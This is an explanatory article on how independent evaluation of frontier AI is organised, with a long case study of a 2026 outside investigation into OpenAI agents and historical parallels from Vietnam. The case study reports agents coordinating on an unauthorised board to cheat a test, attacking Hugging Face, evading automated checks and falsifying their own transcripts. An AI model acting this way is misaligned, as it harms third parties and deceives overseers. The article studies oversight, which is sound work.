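# How to Organise Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI So That the Developer's Account Does Not Dominate

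## What an independent evaluation is and where the developer can shape it

In an independent evaluation of AI, evaluators from outside the company that develops a system test it, or examine how the developer builds and guards it, and report what they find. Most disputes concern frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly act on computers without a person directing each step.

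Some evaluators measure capability, such as whether the model can plan a laboratory procedure or break into a network when it tries, while others study behaviour, such as whether it lies or goes beyond its task. Others test the safeguards by trying to get past the refusals and filters meant to keep dangerous help from the public. Some examine the developer's practices instead of the model, for instance whether staff follow the company's own safety policy. The effort varies widely. AI Lab Watch, a blog on developers' safety practices, contrasted red-teaming, in which an expert probes a model for about ten hours, with standardised tests that a specialist team has spent some 10,000 hours developing.

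The developer is usually the first to use the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluations feed a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides whether to release a model. Developers then often publish a system card, their own report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, which governments, customers and journalists can read. No law requires developers to admit outside evaluators, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Researchers also told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, a problem that independence does not fix.

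### Who does the evaluating

Developers test their own models in-house. Their staff know the system best, and their employer has a stake in the answer.

A developer can also hire a contractor, as Anthropic has done with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds the work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group.

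Other outsiders evaluate models by invitation and take no fee. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company invites outsiders to do. Some apply their own methods to an early version of a model. Subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys. Others review experiments that OpenAI ran. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, reviewers commented on the company's worst-case tests, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted. Such a review can improve an experiment, but the developer still runs it.

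Government institutes are publicly funded, but they too depend on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with the American and British institutes as voluntary agreements.

Finally, researchers can study the public version of a model without the developer's cooperation. They need no approval to publish, but they see little more than a customer does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also risk losing access or facing legal threats. Mutual testing by rival developers fits none of these types. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*).

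### One evaluation, seven points of influence

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, evaluated Astra before OpenAI released it publicly. SecureBio then published a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and NPR reported the main facts. OpenAI's 2025 general terms cover most of the other steps, though SecureBio's own contract may differ. A developer can shape the outcome at seven points between the contract and the release decision.

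1. Who is chosen. The developer decides which organisation to invite. It may also vet individuals: under the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026, the company in many cases approves each team member, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

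2. Who pays. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. That excludes buying a verdict, but an evaluator may still hope for the next contract.

3. What the evaluator can see, and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, and SecureBio ended up with four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

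4. Which questions the evaluator asks. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, that is, the range of questions and materials it covered. OpenAI did not have to strike out a single question for this to happen; a short deadline was enough.

5. Which evidence the developer supplies. OpenAI gives outside testers "select evaluation results" along with the model. Reviews of a company's practices lean even harder on such material. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which Anthropic provided. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

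6. Who challenges the draft. The developer normally reads it before the public does, and knows more about the system than anyone else who could object. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR sent the companies a draft one week ahead, as notice and not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Unless somebody equally well informed reads the draft looking for undue optimism, the pressure comes from one side.

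7. Who controls publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require its written approval before an evaluator publishes. Many readers will in any case meet the finding only as a summary in the developer's system card.

The release decision then stays with the developer. This does not prove that OpenAI distorted SecureBio's findings, and a rushed test can still be honest. METR provides better evidence that dependence changes an evaluator's conduct. It wrote in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the exercise's design and its own judgement calls. It gave the example of setting a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

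### Framing, lying, context and correction

A developer can use all seven points without lying, by framing the evidence for readers through its choice of questions, comparisons, context, emphasis and wording.

In an invented example, an evaluator sets a model 100 hacking tasks and the model completes 30. If the developer reports 20, it is lying. If it shows that ten of the failed tasks were impossible because files were missing, it is correcting an error, and the correction makes the model look more dangerous, since 30 out of 90 is a higher rate. If it points out that the evaluator tested a version without the filters that customers will face, it is adding honest context. But the developer could also ask for a summary that opens with the failures and compares the model with professional hackers, leaving out its predecessor, which completed ten tasks. Every figure in that summary would be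 true, yet it would leave a minister with a very different impression than being told, just as accurately, that the number of completed tasks had tripled in one generation.

Context and framing can be hard to tell apart because the same sentence can serve as either. It helps to ask whether the developer would have offered the same kind of fact if it had supported the opposite conclusion, and whether the reader can still find what the summary omits. Evaluators also frame their findings, since no report includes everything, so it matters who chooses what goes in and whether anyone can contest those choices.

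In one example, Anthropic published a review, written by its model Claude, of part of its own risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review called the text candid and largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", because that section relied on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly. A model's review of its own maker is weak evidence, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has acknowledged that although its reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

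### Independence of mind, of money and of access

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. This is independence of mind. Evaluators have financial independence if their income does not come from the company under test, and independence of access if they can see what they need, and keep seeing it, without relying on the developer's goodwill.

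An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. METR takes no fees, and its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Yet NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An academic with a grant and an ordinary user account is freer to offend developers but sees far less. The firm Faculty may see a great deal, but Anthropic pays for its work. Independence of mind is the hardest kind to verify from outside, and personal ties complicate it in a small field. Some METR staff have close relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance firm Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the industry.

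Adan and colleagues tried to measure how much access matters by coding twelve African evaluation projects for who controlled the test design and who controlled the infrastructure, meaning computing, data, funding and model access. No project that controlled the design but not the infrastructure was more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the coding, which counts needing a provider's approval as a loss of independence. The finding still fits invited evaluators well enough. METR, for example, can design any test it likes, but on an unreleased model it can run only the tests that the developer makes possible.

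### From the pilots of 2023 to the pledges of 2026

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals and part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. That July Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had "submitted its models to independent evaluators". The statement was accurate, but a senator could easily have imagined a more rigorous evaluation than the one that took place. METR later clarified that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude" and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, there was no formal expectation that the results would inform deployment, and its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular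 task) and never had access to the final version.

For a while, developers rarely gave outside evaluators access to models before release. After Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case, and judged that access minimal. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported the US government's first such agreements, in August 2024, which promised access to major new models before and after release. That November, the American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model solved 36% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks and, under attack, gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

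By 2026 outsiders were also examining companies from within. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer. It promised a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to let them verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. It cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such evaluators a good idea and said that OpenAI would adopt them too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry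 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

The two companies have since taken different approaches. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, that they had roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, and that the company could not veto their findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. OpenAI's four November agreements are narrower pilots. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge because none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That seems right on the terms published so far. Both pledges remain voluntary, though Amodei (2026), in *We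 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

### Why developers set limits

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access besides protecting their image, most obviously security. Some tests require a model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if attackers obtained it, and attackers do target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

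Companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion include barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having company employees watch them at work. Watching the evaluators may protect secrets, but it may also discourage employees from speaking frankly to them.

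Legal exposure has become a practical worry for developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A candid internal document shared with an evaluator could surface in a case like that. Anthropic does not share any legally privileged material with METR. Accuracy is the least controversial reason for developers to be involved, since outsiders misread unfamiliar systems and a wrong finding misleads the public whether it is too harsh or too lenient.

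Each of these reasons can justify withholding information, but each can also be a pretext for avoiding embarrassment. Trade secrets cause the most trouble because what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters.

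## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart from one another. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and used it to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them on contract. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The 91-page report covers the findings about the agents, the agreement with OpenAI, the data the researchers received at each stage and the history of the drafts. Few evaluations document so fully how a developer's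 choices affected them.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The team was originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, for six days in all. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the three investigators could read the agents' logs only on the premises, and Cotra said they stayed until ten each night.

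OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator rights over one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' data supported the end date for the attacks on Hugging Face, but checking the start date was outside their remit. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed period also left out a good deal of activity, since by OpenAI's own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

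Within those dates the team could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. Six of these resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the one about the test.

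That question was reasonable, and the answer was informative. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But the question also draws attention to the flawed test, and the agreement had no matching question about how OpenAI's training had produced agents so ready to cheat.

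METR had wanted to ask about training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside experts should lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. The agreement with OpenAI excluded where the agents' behaviour came from, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore report a lot about the agents but almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

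METR took no fee, as is its rule, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The credits were a working tool, not income, but the investigation could not have gone ahead in its final form without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could process text, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

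The investigators could not query the internal research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not access it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently, which is the usual way to find out what caused a behaviour. They also had to request each dataset because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they did speak at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

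### How the selection of transcripts limited the early drafts

The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down along the way. On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80, together with some 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full collection of 1.2 million board entries. (Agents had cut files into many pieces, so these entries amounted to a little over 70,000 messages and files.)

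OpenAI had picked this set of roughly 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. That is a sensible way to start investigating a break-in, but it tends to pick out agents at the moment of breaking in and can easily miss those that spent their time organising others or working out how to fool the test.

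On its second visit, the team measured how much was missing from its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of them to agents in its transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, so the investigators had been trying to explain the attack from a minority of the activity behind it.

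OpenAI provided the fuller data after some bargaining. On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader datasets and said it was willing to go ahead without them as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling the data would take substantial extra time. The team therefore warned in its 7 August draft that important events might be missing. Five days later OpenAI replied with its own estimate of the gap and offered a more complete set. The published timeline does not prove that the warning prompted the offer, but a company about to be named in a report has more reason to fix a gap that someone has measured than to answer a general complaint about access.

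For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select transcripts. It took every transcript from the relevant test between 7 and 13 July that contained the name of the board's location followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages. Nobody had to judge which agents mattered, and the investigators had proposed a similar search. The rule produced 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts.

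They traced another 100 random messages. This time they found the exact action behind the message in 93 cases and only the responsible agent in six more. One message remained unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

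The conclusions changed along with the data:

| Draft sent to OpenAI | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August, revised 2 August | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, since they did not know how OpenAI had built the datasets or what was missing |
| 7 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethical limits and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
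| 19 August | About 1,300 | How the large joint projects developed, how particular agents organised them, and that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

The investigators made some basic mistakes early on. They took the word "PHASEONE", which kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. An early search for deception also missed all the falsified transcripts. A later search found at least 96, about 7% of the total, in which the recorded result of a command differed from what the command had produced. The examples they found were small tests that were easy to spot, though the team could not exclude subtler ones.

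Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Had the team stopped after the two days originally planned, it could have published an honest report without either of these findings. The first selection narrowed the findings, though nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide them. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and it checked the outsiders' estimate with a larger sample, to its own disadvantage.

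Even for the final dataset, the investigators relied in places on attestations, which are formal statements by the developer that the evaluator accepts without checking directly. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. It also attested that it had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July and that nothing critical had happened on that board in the preceding days. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe.

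Tracing messages from the board back to the agents that wrote them cannot reveal conversations held entirely off the board, and agents did communicate elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but did not examine it carefully. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained rights that might have let them alter it. The investigators thought tampering unlikely, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

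### Using an OpenAI model to read the evidence

The three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents because they had only six days to cover 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. They searched for particular behaviours, traced the sampled messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but admitted that they often had to defer to the agents. They wrote that a comparable investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without such help.

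Some of the resulting errors were ordinary careless mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets.

Worse, Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not say plainly that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the offending agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

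This weakness affects some findings much more than others. The team reported that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely about deceiving humans. This is one of the report's more reassuring results, but it came from searches that Sol conducted. If Sol described agents too charitably, as the investigators feared, reasoning about deceiving humans may have been more common than reported. Bias could also lead to overstatement, because a credulous reader may take the agents' talk of teams, owners and deadlines at face value and make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

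The explanation of why agents joined the attack also needs care, because it relies on an analysis by Sol that the investigators said they had not had time to inspect carefully. Sol found that 97 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour were seeking access to the program that scored their work, or information about it. The investigators' reconstruction of when events occurred is more reliable because they could check a sample of it, whereas there is no comparable way to check why an agent acted. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from clues such as a clock reading inside a transcript. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found that their estimates were within a few minutes.

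The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They noticed no instance of it, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think that the analysis agents had tried to sabotage the investigation, but he doubted that this would hold for future ones. The arrangement has another drawback for an outside evaluator, because the company under investigation made the tool that selected which passages the investigators read.

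### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

The agreement guaranteed that the investigators could give a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would show readers where OpenAI had removed something. The investigators also kept the right to state at the top of the report whether anything important had been removed without such a notice. They stated that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

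The marked cuts give an idea of what OpenAI wanted to protect. It removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model, how much computing power individual agents had, and how often their working environments had crashed and restarted. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In at least one case they left the evidence out because the extract was not among the 30 and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it.

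Redactions like these can weaken a report without changing its conclusions. For example, the investigators first calculated that the restarts had erased about 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board from the transcripts, then judged that figure too high and settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change. The lower figure agrees with the message tracing, but readers cannot check the argument for it.

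OpenAI commented on more than confidential material. It returned feedback or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and Wijk and colleagues write that in response they made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes presumably fixed errors, which OpenAI was in the best position to catch, but others may have softened accurate statements. Wijk and colleagues do not list the changes, so readers without access to the private drafts cannot tell the two kinds apart.

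OpenAI saw drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, although it was partly informed by their work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two documents appeared on the same day, and OpenAI's ran to 37 pages. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months of the affair, in less depth than the investigators' report. The investigators' terms did not include checking its claims.

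In a footnote, the investigators make an admission similar to the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report. They were "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. This influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they "stand by" their "substantive claims and conclusions".

Both statements can be true. The admission shows that the pressure existed, but not how much it changed the report. Cotra wrote on her own Substack that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Such a sentence would be out of place in a joint technical report, whoever reviewed it, so the difference in tone does not prove that OpenAI's comments softened the report. Her post does show that the agreement left the investigators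 free to give their opinions in public.

### Precedent or public relations

Some readers said the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could delete text, stop supplying free computing and invite nobody the next time, while taking credit for having let outsiders in. Mother Jones raised a similar objection to OpenAI's later agreements with assessors, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the investigators examine.

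Others objected mainly to the investigation's scope. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's chief executive at Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the appeal to intellectual property. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have secrets.

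The praise came largely from people who had taken part. An OpenAI spokesperson called the collaboration "an important precedent for the industry" and said the company would use what it had learned to better support later investigations. The investigators also called it an excellent precedent. They valued their early involvement, the staff who answered questions during a busy period, and the release of more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their gratitude may well be sincere, but in the same document they admit that they did not want to discourage other developers.

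The evidence in the report suggests that the critics are right about the investigation's scope but go too far in denying that it had any independence. The investigators chose their own methods, stated in writing that their first dataset was inadequate, and obtained a better one. They then published unfavourable findings about OpenAI's product, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI had decided beforehand that the findings would cover its agents and not its own conduct, and that limit remained in place during the investigators' six days on site.

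The case's value as a precedent depends on which parts of it developers repeat. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies still report such events voluntarily. OpenAI's own terms also varied between reviews. METR and Redwood were reviewing the company's monitoring system in a separate pilot during the same weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in this pilot they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

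## How optimistic official assessments misled decisions in war, spaceflight and aviation

Outsiders can rarely compare what an AI company's staff knew with what the company told its evaluators, because the company's files are closed. Governments have opened the files on several older failures, so historians and investigators can see who first reported bad news and where it stopped being passed on. The records are unusually full for the Vietnam War, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and the war in Afghanistan.

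### Vietnam in 1963

At the start of 1963 the United States had about 10,000 military advisers in South Vietnam, helping its army fight the Viet Cong, who were communist insurgents. Senior officials thought the war was going so well that they were planning to bring most of the advisers home. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Ford recounts how an official assessment came to support their view. He was a senior analyst in the CIA office that wrote the assessment. He concedes that this is a hazard to scholarship, but he quotes at length from the agency's files.

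That February, analysts from the CIA and other agencies finished a draft National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement issued in the name of all US intelligence agencies. It described poor morale, weak leadership and communist infiltration in the South Vietnamese army. John McCone, the CIA's director, rejected it and told the analysts to consult "the people who know Vietnam best". Most of the people he named were running the war or making policy on it, and all of them found the draft too bleak. General Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief of staff, wanted the passage on poor leadership heavily qualified because the American advisory team was "very sensitive on this topic". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, objected to the passages on South Vietnamese soldiers' brutality because Radio Hanoi made the same charges.

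The analysts had evidence for those passages. One of them, George Carver, reported that practically every mid-ranking officer military intelligence had interviewed on returning from Vietnam agreed with the draft, but that such views seldom appeared in the command's official correspondence. McNamara, the defence secretary, had ordered the command to send Washington only finished reports. Pentagon intelligence officers complained that the command's estimates were becoming "unassailable" because nobody in Washington could see the underlying facts.

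The final version, of 17 April, began with the judgement that communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving". Some months later McCone apologised to his chief analyst for letting programme officers impose optimistic judgements about their own progress. Ford thinks McCone had distrusted his analysts because they had recently been wrong in judging that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba.

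Three weeks after the estimate appeared, McNamara ordered plans to bring the first 1,000 troops home by the end of the year. The Pentagon had been planning the withdrawal since mid-1962, so the estimate did not prompt the idea, but it gave officials an authoritative reason to keep their existing beliefs.

By September, South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was in open conflict with the country's Buddhists, and Washington sent two men to see whether the war effort was suffering: Victor Krulak, a Marine general who advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had criticised the February draft, and Joseph Mendenhall, a diplomat. Hughes, Selverstone and colleagues, in *John F. Kennedy, David E. Bell, McGeorge Bundy, Michael V. Forrestal*, transcribed the tape of the White House meeting on 10 September at which the two reported. Their accounts differed so much that President Kennedy asked, "You both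 went to the same country?" Krulak said that the war was being won despite the regime's defects, while Mendenhall said that the United States could not win unless Diem's brother and chief adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, left power.

An official at the meeting suggested that the two men's accounts differed because one had talked to soldiers and the other to civilians. According to the CIA's *Presidential Meeting on Vietnam, 10 September 1963* (1963), Krulak had spoken to 87 American advisers and some Vietnamese in two days. Rufus Phillips, who ran the American rural aid programme, pointed out that the advisers had orders not to discuss politics with their Vietnamese counterparts. They could therefore hardly know what those counterparts thought of the regime, and interviewing more advisers would not have helped.

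Krulak replied that his advisers were judging the war, not palace intrigue. Phillips then disputed the military picture as well. He said that in Long An province, just south of Saigon, the Viet Cong had wiped out about 60% of the fortified villages the strategy relied on, and he did not connect these losses with the political crisis. Krulak answered that he would take the word of Paul Harkins, the American commander in Vietnam, over Phillips's. Somebody asked whether the others accepted Phillips's figures, and the recorded answer was "I'm not sure". The group weighed the rank of the witnesses, although a visit to Long An could have settled the question.

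This time the president heard the contrary evidence in the same meeting as the optimistic assessment, but the result was deadlock. Kennedy asked for a plan for phased cuts in aid and told the departments to stop airing their differences in the press. Six days later, Forrestal (1963) complained in *Memorandum From Michael V. Forrestal of the National Security Council Staff* that the principal officials' basic attitudes had not changed for a week. In a note reproduced in the State Department's *Period of Interlude, September 7–October 22, 1963*, Forrestal called Phillips the only reporter with first-hand, long-term knowledge of both Saigon and the countryside.

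According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Walkthrough Vietnam in Late 1963*, the decision to start withdrawing 1,000 troops came after another mission, by McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, so it can't be blamed on Krulak's report alone. In December, after a coup in which Diem was killed, McCone wrote that the South Vietnamese statistics Washington had used to judge the war were "grossly in error".

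### The count of the enemy in 1967

By 1967 the American command in Vietnam (MACV) was fighting a war of attrition. It predicted that the enemy would soon lose troops faster than it could replace them, which made the size of the enemy's forces politically important. MACV estimated that size at just under 300,000.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, thought the official estimate of enemy strength was far too low. In a broadcast transcript that the CIA kept on file, he describes finding a captured document that gave a figure of 50,000 guerrillas and militiamen for a single province, Binh Dinh, where the official figure was 4,500. Most of the disagreement concerned such irregulars, many of them part-time. MACV's figure for them came from a 1962 estimate by the team of another CIA analyst, George Allen, who called it a "guesstimate".

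| Date | Source of the figure | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, in reply to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Compromise between MACV and the CIA | 249,000, with a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadres and none for irregulars |
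| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | 208,000 at most, counting regular troops and guerrillas |

MACV had respectable arguments for leaving the irregulars out. These forces were hard to categorise, there was little solid intelligence on them, and MACV considered them militarily unimportant. But its officers gave other reasons in private. General Creighton Abrams, MACV's deputy commander, warned in August 1967 that including two groups of village defence forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wrote that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion, since the command had been "projecting an image of success". Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's counting section, told Allen that he personally agreed with the CIA's 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued the command's case against the CIA, admitted years later that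 he had not believed MACV's figure either.

Adams (1984), in *Oral History Transcript*, says that the serious trouble began with a change of intelligence chief at MACV, and that Hawkins also dated it to that change. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, a superior at the CIA told Adams to drop the subject because counting the enemy was MACV's job, and the agency circulated one of his reports without sending it to MACV or the National Security Council. The CIA later replied that Adams had put his case to most of the senior officers concerned and had helped draft the 1967 estimate. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can hear a dissenter many times and still keep his numbers from the people who need them.

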